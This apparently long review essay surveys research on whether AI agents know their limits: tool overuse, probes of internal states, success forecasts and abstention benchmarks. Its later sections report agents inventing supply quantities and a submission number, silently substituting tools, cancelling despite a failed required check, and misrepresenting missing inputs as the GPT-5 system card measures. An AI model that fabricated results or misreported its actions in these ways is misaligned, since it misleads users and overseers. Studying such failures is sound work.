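In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), Zeng, You and colleagues gave 16 models school mathematics problems and the option of running Python code. They counted a problem as easy for a model if the model solved it in at least four of eight attempts without the tool. Gemini 3 ran code about as often on easy problems (0.86 times per problem) as on hard ones (0.88). With the tool, its accuracy fell from 98.0% to 86.5% on the easy problems and rose from 11.9% to 62.9% on the hard ones. Chance may explain a little of each change, because the researchers used the same attempts to sort the problems and to measure accuracy without the tool.

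For a finer measure of ability, the researchers had models attempt each problem 1,024 times without tools. If a model could judge its own limits, it should call tools less often as its success rate rises, but they found no consistent relationship. Qwen3-8B made an average of 2.2 calls on problems it got right more than 90% of the time. The exact number is doubtful, since the paper also reports 0.56 calls for this model on easy school problems. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no calls on problems they got right less than 20% of the time.

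Zeng and colleagues think that in those cases the model wrongly believed it had solved the problem. They didn't measure what the model believed, but the explanation is plausible. When models did badly, their answers tended to vary widely over the 1,024 attempts. Anyone who saw all the answers would have a clear warning, but an agent that works through a problem once sees only one.

One proposed cause of tool overuse is training that rewards only a correct final answer, since extra calls don't lower the reward. During such training, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 calls per problem to 6.8. Subtracting 0.05 from the reward for each call cut the average number of calls on three test sets from 5.1 to 1.7, while accuracy fell by only 1.1 points.

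A model can make fewer calls without choosing them better. On the 30 competition problems from 2024, the same change halved the number of calls, but accuracy fell from 40.0% to 35.8%. The model may have learned mainly to avoid calls. All these experiments used one tool, Python, and one subject, mathematics.

### What a model's internal state reveals

A model can fail to call a needed tool because it doesn't recognise the need, or because it recognises the need but doesn't act on it. Cheng and colleagues used linear probes to distinguish these cases. A linear probe multiplies each number in a model's internal state by a weight and adds up the results, and a total above a threshold counts as "yes". Training sets the weights, which together define a direction in the space of possible internal states.

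One probe was trained to predict whether the model needed a tool, and another to predict whether it was about to call one. The probe for calls worked well on both arithmetic and TruthfulQA questions. The probe for need worked fairly well on arithmetic but less well on TruthfulQA, where the wording gives little clue to how hard a question is.

If the model called tools because of the need that the first probe detects, the two directions should be similar. They were partly aligned in the middle layers of some models. But they were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the last word of the question, where the next word is determined. The same was true of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. The cosine of the angle between the directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

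This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal. The models' calls were also only loosely related to their needs, so probes trained to predict the two should differ anyway.

For each question in both sets, the researchers then compared whether Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B needed the tool, what the need probe indicated, and whether the model called the tool. In most mismatches between need and action, the probe correctly indicated whether the tool was needed but the model did the opposite, even in many cases where the probe was almost certain. The researchers call this a "knowing-doing gap". It includes unnecessary calls, which account for over 90% of Qwen3-8B's mismatches on arithmetic.

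The comparison may overstate recognition because it seems to include the questions used to train the probe. TruthfulQA had only about 570 training questions, and a probe with thousands of weights can fit that few almost perfectly, even if the labels are random.

Another of their experiments is a fairer test because it used only new questions. They forced the model to call the tool when the probe indicated a need and blocked the call when it didn't, so the remaining mismatches are the probe's errors. The last column shows what the mismatch would be if the model never called a tool, calculated from the full set of questions.

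| Model and questions | Model decides | Probe decides | Never call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 28% |

The probe did better than never calling a tool in all four cases, so the internal states contain information about whether a tool is needed. The probe made the most difference for Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, removing the calculator would have achieved most of the improvement.

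A probe that predicts need on arithmetic may be detecting the length of a sum rather than a judgment of ability, since longer sums are harder. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. When the researchers pushed the internal state along the "call" direction, however, they reversed at least 94% of the mistaken decisions on arithmetic. They didn't try this with the "need" direction, arguing that no output reveals what a model internally recognises. But they could have checked whether the push changed how often the model called the tool, which would have shown whether the "need" direction influences the decision.

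### Estimating need and utility

Wu and colleagues trained similar estimators for six open models, using small neural networks that read each model's final internal state. The estimator of whether a question needed a search could rank a question that did above one that didn't 68% of the time, averaged over the six models and three search tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimator of whether a search would improve the answer scored 63%, or 61% when it also had a description of the tool.

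Need should be easier to estimate than utility because it depends only on the model and the question, and the model's internal state reflects both. Utility also depends on what the search will return and how well the model will use it, neither of which is determined when the model decides whether to search. The measured difference is modest, though, and utility was easier to estimate in five of the 18 combinations of model and task.

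Even an imperfect estimate of need can help when calls are limited. When it could search for at most 40% of the names, Qwen3-30B-IT scored 0.74 when it chose which ones to search for and 0.78 when the need estimator chose. But the estimator ranked all 500 names before any searches were made, while the model used its searches in the order the names came. An agent that receives requests one at a time couldn't rank them in advance, so it would probably gain less from the estimator.

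### Is underuse a failure to notice or a failure to act?

Asking a model is a more direct way to find out what it recognises. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks in two ways. In one, the model marked each tool on its list as needed or not, without doing the task, and in the other it did the task. The correct answers were the same for every model, because a tool counted as needed if it did something that language models in general can't, such as fetching live data or sending an email.

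On the 310 tasks in which every step needed a tool, the models' lists of needed tools scored 97% to 99% on average when compared with the correct lists, but their actual calls scored between 56% and 97%. When a model made the wrong calls, it had usually named the right tools when asked (in 79% to 97% of cases, depending on the model). This looks like strong evidence that models recognise which tools they need but then fail to call them.

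However, the tool lists for these tasks seem to have contained only the required tools, since the models almost never named an extra one. A model that marked every tool as needed would therefore have scored 100%. Qwen3-235B, without its thinking mode, came close to doing that, scoring 98.7% on these tasks but only 8.0% on 398 tasks that needed no tools, such as translations and summaries.

GPT-5's results are better evidence that a model can tell when it needs tools, because it scored 96.6% when tools were needed and 94.2% when they weren't. Yet it made the wrong calls on 23% of the tasks that needed tools, and in about nine out of ten of those cases it had named the right tools when asked. Some of these failures may have been reasonable, since a model that paused to ask the user for confirmation would also count as underusing its tools. GPT-5.5 made the wrong calls on only 10% of these tasks.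 Thinking before acting helped some models, and it raised the score for Qwen3-235B's calls from 57% to 97%.

GPT-5 could recognise the need when asked, but its answers don't show that it had done so while working. Being asked can change what a model does. When Cheng and colleagues asked their four small models whether a tool was necessary before the models decided whether to call it, the decision changed on 18% to 49% of the questions. The models' answers were also a poor guide to their needs. Llama 3.1 8B answered that it needed no tool for any TruthfulQA question, although it needed help with 28% of them. A probe could detect much of that need from the model's internal state, so the model apparently had information that it couldn't report.

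The probe's error rate on new questions roughly limits how much of Llama 3.1 8B's underuse it could have missed. On arithmetic, the model failed to make a needed call on about 30% of the problems, and the probe was wrong about need on about 15%. Even if all the probe's errors fell on the problems where the model failed to make a needed call, it would still have detected the need in about half of them. On TruthfulQA, both figures are about 16%, so the probe could have missed every case of underuse.

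Models therefore probably underuse tools both because they miss the need for help and because they fail to act on it. With long sums and requests for live data, the need is usually apparent from the question, and models often fail to act on information they have. With factual questions, and with mathematics problems where a wrong solution looks right, the model may never notice that it needs help. Even on arithmetic, it may be too strong to say that models ignore a signal of need, because nobody has shown that the signal affects their decisions. If a probe can read the signal but the agent can neither report it nor act on it, the need does not count as a known unknown for the agent.

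A developer can prevent the mistakes that are easiest to avoid without settling this question. The Lisbon agent's harness could run every total through the calculator, whether or not the model calls it, and let the model decide only whether to use slow or expensive tools.

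## Predicting success before and during a task

Running every total through a calculator removes one source of error, but a booking for six travellers can fail in many other ways. Before the agent starts, a developer could have the harness prompt it to estimate its overall chance of success. If these estimates are reliable, a low one is a reason to ask for help or hand the job to a stronger model, even when the agent can't identify what would go wrong.

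### What makes a forecast good

Forecasts are calibrated if tasks with a forecast of 70% succeed about 70% of the time. Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the actual success rate, when that difference is positive. Discrimination is a separate quality, the ability to give higher forecasts to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. (The 68% for the hidden-state estimator of search need in the previous section is a figure of this kind.)

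Suppose an agent forecasts 90% for each of ten solo trips and 70% for each of ten group trips, then completes six of the solo trips and one of the group trips. Its average forecast was 80% and its success rate 35%, so it was overconfident by 45 points, and it overestimated both kinds of trip. Yet it ranked them fairly well. The seven successes and 13 failures form 91 pairs. The successful trip had the higher forecast in 54 of them, the two tied in 33, and the failed trip had the higher forecast in four:

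AUROC = (54 + 33/2) / 91 ≈ 0.77

A developer who knew these results could replace 90% with 60% and 70% with 10%. This would calibrate the forecasts without changing their order, so the AUROC would stay the same. An agent that forecast 35% for every trip would also be calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and its forecasts wouldn't help in choosing which trips to decline.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found the same pattern in research mathematics. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling. After they excluded problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average forecast for these was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its AUROC was 0.71, though this estimate is imprecise because there were only nine successes. The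 model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70, so its ratings would have helped a mathematician choose which problems to try first. The selection explains part of the overconfidence, because the problems a model rates highly will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated.

### Forecasts before coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested models' forecasts of their own success in three experiments. In the first, models read 1,140 short Python tasks and, without attempting them, estimated their chance of solving each one. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could have used it to solve the task before giving its forecast. They warned the models in the prompt that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake.

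Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would succeed at. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to have higher AUROCs. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, although several of their models had higher AUROCs than most of the Claude models.

In the second experiment, a model played a software contractor and received nine offers in a row, each paying $1 for correct code and charging $1 for incorrect code. For each offer, it forecast its success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it saw the result before the next offer. Half the tasks were ones that all the original models had solved, and the rest were ones they had all failed. The researchers used each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks once. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, while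 one that judged perfectly would accept half the offers and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more, but the larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Every model's average forecast was still above 50% on the ninth contract.

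The successful models gained mainly by accepting fewer contracts, since their AUROCs improved only slightly. Declining contracts at random would have earned them nothing, so they must already have had a useful ranking of the tasks and made better use of it after some failures. Their instructions also included a strong hint to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

Barkan and colleagues then checked whether the models' decisions were consistent with their forecasts. For each level of profit so far, they looked for a forecast threshold above which a model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. Such thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions. The models were risk-averse. When the possible gain and loss were equal, they accepted a contract only if they forecast better than even odds of success. Their decisions were therefore roughly rational given their forecasts,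 and they lost money mostly because the forecasts were too high.

This differs from the tool calls in the previous section, which often went against what a model's internal state indicated. One reason may be that each model wrote its numerical forecast and its decision on the same line, so the forecast could directly influence the decision. An agent may decide less consistently when nobody asks it for a forecast.

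### When failure costs more than success earns

Suppose a contract pays $1 for success but costs $3 for failure. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected gain in dollars is:

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3

The expected profit is positive only if *p* is above 75%. A model that estimates its chance of success at 80% predicts an average gain of $0.20 per contract, so it accepts. If its true chance is 55%, it loses an average of $0.80 per contract.

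The same overestimate does no harm when success pays $1 and failure costs $1, because the threshold is then 50% and a model with a 55% chance is right to accept. Overconfidence matters when it raises the forecast from below the threshold to above it, which happens more easily when failure is expensive. Risk aversion can offset overconfidence. A model that required a forecast of at least 85% would decline the $3 contract, but it would also turn down some contracts worth taking.

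### Forecasts during the work

An agent should be able to improve its forecast as it reads files and sees errors. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues to fix. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls per issue, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventual success. They told the agent in the prompt that accurate estimates mattered more than fixing the issue.

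Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became much less overconfident as it worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on issues they went on to fix, which at first helped separate those issues from the ones they never fixed, but their confidence on the unfixed issues gradually rose too. Most OpenAI models got somewhat better at telling the two kinds of issue apart. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

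In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, make the forecasts. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate of 27%. This drop gave almost no help in telling successful attempts from failed ones, as forecasts seem to have fallen slightly more on the successful attempts (46 points) than on the failed ones (38). Forecasts may have moved in opposite directions in the two studies because Kaddour and colleagues prompted the second agent to look for signs of confusion.

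*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why forecasts made partway through web research are so weak. Agents often abandon one line of search for another, so a forecast made halfway may refer to a path the agent later drops. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, with an average of 8.5 per run. Halfway through a search, five open models stated an average confidence of 77% when their success rate was 31%, and their AUROC was no higher than 0.60, compared with 0.85 at the end.

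Li and colleagues therefore recommend waiting until the agent finishes and restarting if its final confidence is low. Flagging every run with confidence below 90% at the halfway point would catch 96% of failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs would be failures. Since 62% of all runs failed, this is little better than flagging every run. Waiting suits tasks the agent can repeat, such as web searches, but not actions that are hard to undo, such as cancelling a flight. Forecasts made halfway through command-line tasks were more informative, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78, perhaps because early mistakes in those tasks change files and constrain later steps.

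A good AUROC also may not show whether an agent is predicting which tasks it will fail or which attempts at the same task will fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates the two. An agent trained to give calibrated forecasts could predict which tasks it would fail from its first step, but found it much harder to predict which attempts at the same task would fail. In two of three simulated environments, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output matched or beat the trained agent's stated confidence. Such an agent knows that a kind of task is hard for it, but may not notice when an attempt has just gone wrong.

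### Looking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for forecasts before the work began and after it ended. At the end, one reviewing agent judged whether the change to the code was correct, while another was told to find bugs before giving its estimate. The table shows the average forecasts, some calculated from the reported overconfidence, with AUROCs in brackets.

| Model | Actual success | Before the work | Ordinary review | Review that looks for bugs |
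|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Seeing the finished work didn't improve the ranking. For all three models, the AUROC was slightly higher before the work than after an ordinary review, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer.

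Looking for bugs reduced the reviewers' overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. In one task, the agent had to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%. The change failed. The judges of medical notes also tended to miss omissions like this one.

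This doesn't explain the whole improvement. The instruction lowered GPT-5.2 Codex's forecasts about as much on successes (11 points) as on failures (12 points), so a developer could get a better result by correcting the model's ordinary forecasts against past outcomes. Gemini's forecasts fell 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's fell 16 and 8, which suggests that these two models found real bugs. With 100 tasks, neither difference is statistically reliable. The more thorough review also cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

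### Asking about effort and ability

Asking a model for its probability of success may not be the best way to predict whether it will succeed. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks, ranging from coding to recognising emotions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other things, including the effort the task took, its own ability and how pleasant the task was.

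Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did, with higher effort ratings pointing to failure. Using each model's best rating instead of its confidence raised the AUROC by an average of 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the difficulty of the tasks and whether the models were open. A developer would gain less, because the researchers picked the best rating after seeing the results. Pleasantness and the other emotional ratings added little.

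Models' effort ratings predicted success best on tasks that required reasoning, while their confidence and ability ratings did better on factual recall. This is probably because a wrong date takes a model no more effort to produce than a right one. Larger models also reported less effort on the same tasks, which suggests that the rating depends on the model as well as the question.

The researchers then let six models decline hard questions in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 28.2% correctly when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, it was right on 32.2% of the questions it answered. That rose to 35.2% when it first reflected on its confidence, 39.4% when it reflected on effort, and 41.5% when it reflected on confidence, effort and ability together. Gemini 3 Flash gained less than one point from any of these prompts. Its advance ratings helped predict its errors, but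 it rarely declined a question because of them. All of these tests used single questions, so it is unclear whether ratings of effort are as useful over a long task with many tool calls.

### Later models

Most of the agents in the studies by Barkan and Kaddour are now at least about a year old. On question answering, newer models are often better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) groups answers by stated confidence and reports the average gap between confidence and accuracy within those groups. The gap fell from 16.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 6.9 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 19.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 8.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a gap of 34.4 points, and a human tester had the smallest gap.

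Forecasts made before an agent starts a task are still too high, at least among open models. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a leading open model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 to 15 points and the small models by 22 to 41. For one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. Over 32 attempts, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen never did. Qwen's forecast was close to GLM-5.2's success rate, as if Qwen had judged the task without considering its own ability.

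Three papers from autumn 2026 compare the newest models' accuracy with their stated confidence in their answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents that answer questions, *EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents that use satellite records to study changes in land, and *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text.

| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Share right |
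|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Answering questions as an agent | about 98% | about 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Calculations from satellite records | 90% | 94.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Naming an author | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Calculations from satellite records | 71% | 94.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Naming an author | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Naming an author | 23.0% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Naming an author | 43% | 5% |

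Overconfidence is no longer universal. Claude Opus 5.5 is underconfident on satellite records. When it stated a confidence below 70%, it was right 79% of the time, so a harness that discarded those answers would mostly discard correct ones.

A model can be calibrated on one kind of task and not on another. On the satellite calculations, GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence was 78% and its accuracy was 79%. But it was overconfident by 18 points when judging whether other models' text contained made-up claims, according to *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026). Across the judges in that paper, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model for only 15%. Developers who want to rely on an agent's forecasts therefore need to check them on the kind of work the agent will do.

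### What a good forecast leaves out

An agent can forecast its chance of success accurately without identifying what it lacks. Suppose 30 of every 100 trips fail because the hotel requires payment in advance, and the Lisbon agent forecasts a 70% chance of success for every trip. Its forecasts are calibrated, but it may never have considered payment. If the user asks why a trip might fail, the agent may mention sold-out flights. The user then has a reason for caution but doesn't know to provide a credit card.

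Asking an agent to explain its estimated chance of success can help. In one task that Kaddour and colleagues describe, the goal was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the forecasting agent estimated a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was that it might not know the setting's exact internal name without looking it up. An agent can act on a known gap like this by searching the documentation. The agent that reviewed the finished code found the logic sound and estimated an 82% chance of success, but the code failed.

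Calibration on familiar tasks also may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. If the airline starts requiring passengers to register separately, the share of trips that succeed may drop from 70% to 20%. The requests haven't changed, so the agent will probably keep forecasting 70%. Confidence can also be a poor guide to accuracy when the task is unusual. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models guess which answer came from a teenager. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence had essentially no correlation with whether it was right (−0.015), and Claude Fable 5's had only a weak one (0.12).

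A record of past results can correct some of these errors. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores each finished task with the model's stated confidence, the outcome and a short lesson the model writes after learning the outcome. For a new task, the system finds the 50 most similar cases in which the model was about equally confident and calculates their success rate. It then shows the model those cases and averages the success rate with the model's revised estimate. On agent tasks, withholding the least confident 10% of results raised the success rate of the rest by up to 8.7 points.

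When the record holds few similar tasks, the count drifts towards the model's overall success rate at that level of confidence, which is a poor guide to the new task. Like the request log, it also can't reflect a rule the airline has just introduced. The lessons may be more useful than the count once trips start to fail. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent ordered groceries and every call reported success, but the delivery was set for the wrong day because the agent had left out the time slot. The lesson records that omission. A few failed trips could add registration to the Lisbon agent's record in the same way, provided someone finds out why they failed.

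## What agents do when they proceed without what they need

An agent that carries on without something it needs still has to produce a result. In one simulated disaster-relief task, the instructions required the agent to use a particular verification tool to check which supplies were available before submitting a request, but the researchers had removed that tool. Gemini 3 Flash called no tools. It invented the quantities, including 1,200 bottles of water and 450 medical kits, and reported a submission number for a request it had never sent.

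Some agents use a substitute without saying so, and some guess. *AgentAbstain*, a benchmark of paired tasks by Liu and colleagues, includes examples of both. In a task about student aid, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o had no tool for reading the application, so they called another tool that returned different records. Gemini then told the user that the application, which it had never seen, showed no sign of a payment schedule. In another task, the user asked for World Bank data without giving a year, and Gemini 3 Flash picked 2020 without mentioning the choice.

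### Eight reasons to stop

Each of the benchmark's 263 pairs contains a sound task and a flawed version that gives the agent a reason to stop. A model must handle both correctly to get the pair right. Language models wrote the tasks, which run in 42 simulated environments. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each judged 94% to 98% of them to be well designed.

The table shows the eight reasons and the average share of pairs that 17 models got right, calculated from their individual scores.

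| Reason to stop | Example | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient tools | The user wants a Slack message sent, but the agent has only email tools | 67% |
| Tool failure | One tool in a four-step process always returns an error, and no other tool can replace it | 56% |
| Emerging risk | The user wants a temporary folder cleared, but its files carry a "do not delete" label | 55% |
| Missing parameter | The user wants "the patient's record" sent but doesn't name the patient | 51% |
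| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail" could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe | 39% |
| High stakes | The user wants their salary details posted to the company's Slack channel | 36% |
| Conflicting constraints | The user wants the same cabin class as before and also a different one | 33% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says a meeting is at 2 pm, but the calendar shows 3 pm | 28% |

Insufficient tools may be the easiest category partly because some instructions name the missing tool, as in the disaster-relief task, so the agent doesn't have to work out what the task requires. Some of the low scores may also reflect disagreement about what an agent should do. For example, a user who asks an agent to post their salary may want it posted. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between acting and stopping is a convention of the benchmark, and that many organisations would set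 it by policy.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. On average, models did 80.6% of the sound tasks, which they should have done, but stopped on only 59.1% of the flawed ones, which they shouldn't have done. Success on one task in a pair barely predicts success on the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.5% of the sound tasks and 65.4% of the flawed ones. If the two were unrelated, it would get 59.2% of pairs right, which is very close to its actual score. Opus 4.7 passed about 76% of the sound tasks and 79% of the flawed ones, and was the only model better at stopping than at acting.

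Models were no more cautious when a mistake would change something. They declined 63% of the flawed tasks that involved an action, such as sending an email, and 62% of those that involved only providing information.

### Four ways a flawed task can end

Liu and colleagues sorted the runs on flawed tasks by what the agent did and what it told the user:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent held back and openly declined or asked a question | 59.9% |
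| The agent held back but didn't tell the user why | 17.8% |
| The agent carried on as if nothing were wrong | 19.7% |
| The agent acted, then sent a message that read as a refusal | 2.6% |

A silent halt does no direct damage, but the user may not realise that the task is unfinished. If runs that ended this way counted as successes, the best model's score would rise to 74.7%.

The researchers consider the last outcome the most dangerous because it combines an irreversible action with a false assurance that the agent held back. GPT-5.1 had this outcome in about one in ten of its runs on flawed tasks that involved an action. But the model that judged the final messages wasn't shown what the agent had done, so this category probably also includes late but honest reports. In the flight case from the first section, for example, the models truthfully reported that they couldn't rebook, so the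 traveller at least knew to look for another flight.

Sometimes only the environment prevented harm. Three models tried to transfer $5 million from a personal account that held $4,825.33, and the simulated bank declined the transfers for lack of funds. Checking only the account afterwards would not have revealed these attempts.

### Seeing the warning and carrying on

In 97 of the pairs, the agent can discover the problem only by using its tools. The Lisbon agent gets a warning of this kind if the hold tool returns an expiry time with each reservation. Liu and colleagues located the point in each run where the warning first appeared. The agents abstained in 62.6% of these runs. In 27.6%, the agent proceeded after the warning had appeared in a tool's output. In 8.6%, the agent never came across the warning, and in 1.2%, the agent acted before it could have seen the warning.

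In 74% of the failures (27.6 of 37.4), the agent already had the evidence, unlike cases where nothing in the agent's text points to the requirement. The researchers attribute most of these failures to not complying with the warning rather than a lack of awareness.

Some cases support that reading. One user allowed a cancellation only if a verification tool confirmed the traveller's identity, and the researchers made the tool return an error every time. GPT-5.5 called the tool five times, then cancelled anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 never called it and checked the account record instead, which served the purpose of the user's condition but didn't satisfy it as written. Of the seven models described, only GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 refused to cancel. In another task, GPT-5.4 wrote that a file was confidential and embargoed, then gave the user an "internal-style" analysis of its contents.

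But an agent can read a warning without recognising it as one. In one health data task, a location log put the user at two points 7 km apart within ten minutes, which is too fast for someone on foot. None of the models worked out the speed. Gemini 3 Flash ran a tool that checked only whether the times matched, and reported that everything was "in full alignment". The 74% includes such failures, so it is an upper limit on how often agents knowingly ignored a warning.

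The models also differed in how thoroughly they looked. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the GPT-5 family missed the warning in at most 3.1% of runs, while the other models missed it in 8% to 20%. Agents that stopped usually made only one to three more tool calls after the warning appeared. Luo, Wen and Wang (2026) study this delay directly in *Agentic Abstention*, using tasks in which an agent can waste many turns on futile actions.

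### Conflicts that never reach the answer

Conflicting evidence was the hardest category in AgentAbstain. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) studied how agents handle such conflicts during long research tasks. They picked questions on which a model confidently held a wrong belief, so that an agent built on that model was likely to find evidence against it. They then measured whether the agent recognised the conflict, whether it made another tool call to resolve it, and, when its final answer was wrong, whether that answer admitted any remaining uncertainty.

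Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, recognised conflicts very well on one set of web-search questions, with an F1 score of 90%. But on MoNaCo, a set of questions that take many steps to research, it admitted uncertainty in only 13.9% of its wrong answers. GPT-5, running in the OpenHands harness, did so in 1.6%. Anyone reading only the final answers would rarely have learned that the agent had found contrary evidence.

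In runs that ended with a wrong answer, the right answer was most likely to first appear in the first tenth of the run. This doesn't prove that the agent noticed a conflict then, since it may have listed the right answer as one of several possibilities.

Sun and colleagues then added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On MoNaCo, GPT-5 admitted uncertainty in 60.7% of its wrong answers, up from 1.6%, but its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. Claude Code's rate of admitting uncertainty rose to 60.8%. The models could evidently express doubt when told to. But the measure covers only wrong answers, so an agent that added a caveat to every answer would score 100%, and some of the rise may come from indiscriminate hedging.

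### Tools that fail without an error message

An agent has much less evidence that something is missing when a tool returns partial data that looks complete. Suppose the Lisbon agent's hotel search finds 200 hotels but returns only the first 20, with no note about the rest. The agent may then tell the user that it has found the cheapest hotel in the city.

*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) defines a silent failure as a call that appears to succeed but returns insufficient information for the task, without alerting the agent or the user. The paper reports an audit of ToolUniverse, a system that connects AI agents to scientific databases. The agent calls software known as a wrapper, which sends the request to the database's API, the interface that the database offers to other programs. Both the wrapper and the API can lose information.

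The researchers had a language model compare the documentation for each layer, list suspected mismatches, and write concrete questions to test them. An agent then answered the questions. For 15 databases, two of the researchers checked the results and confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases. Of the 91 failures, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper.

Missing data or fields were the most common problem, with 38 occurrences. For example, the website of AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows how likely a peptide is to kill microbes or damage red blood cells, but its API omits both figures. The search in another database, ChIP-Atlas, couldn't distinguish a molecule from a chemically modified version of it, so the agent received irrelevant results.

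The researchers designed the audit's test cases around suspected faults, so the 46% failure rate can't be assumed to hold for ordinary database queries. Few of the confirmed failures began with the agent's own interpretation, so a better model would not have prevented most of them, though it might have noticed and reported more of them.

Singh and colleagues observed that their agent usually reported an obvious failure, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that a list might be incomplete. This omission could turn a harmless limit on the number of records into a false scientific claim. They don't say how often this happened, and they tested only one agent, built on a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite.

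In many of these failures, the agent doesn't notice what is missing because the tool's output contains no sign of it. A developer can fix this with little work. If the hotel search returned "20 of 200 results", the agent would know there were 180 more hotels and could ask for the next page.

### What developers found in their own tests

AI companies have tested for some of the same failures before releasing their models. The system card for GPT-5, a safety report OpenAI published with the model in August 2025, describes three tests in which OpenAI removed or broke something the model needed. The table shows how often each model's responses misrepresented its reasoning or actions, which OpenAI classes as deception.

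| What was missing | OpenAI o3 | GPT-5 with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The image, in questions about charts | 87% | 9% |
| A working browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Something essential to a coding task, such as network access | 47% | 17% |

When o3 was given no chart, it nearly always answered as if it had one. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on very similar tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them, so its improvement over o3 may not carry over fully to other kinds of gap. On AbstentionBench, the collection of unanswerable questions described earlier, GPT-5 abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, only a little better than o3's 44%.

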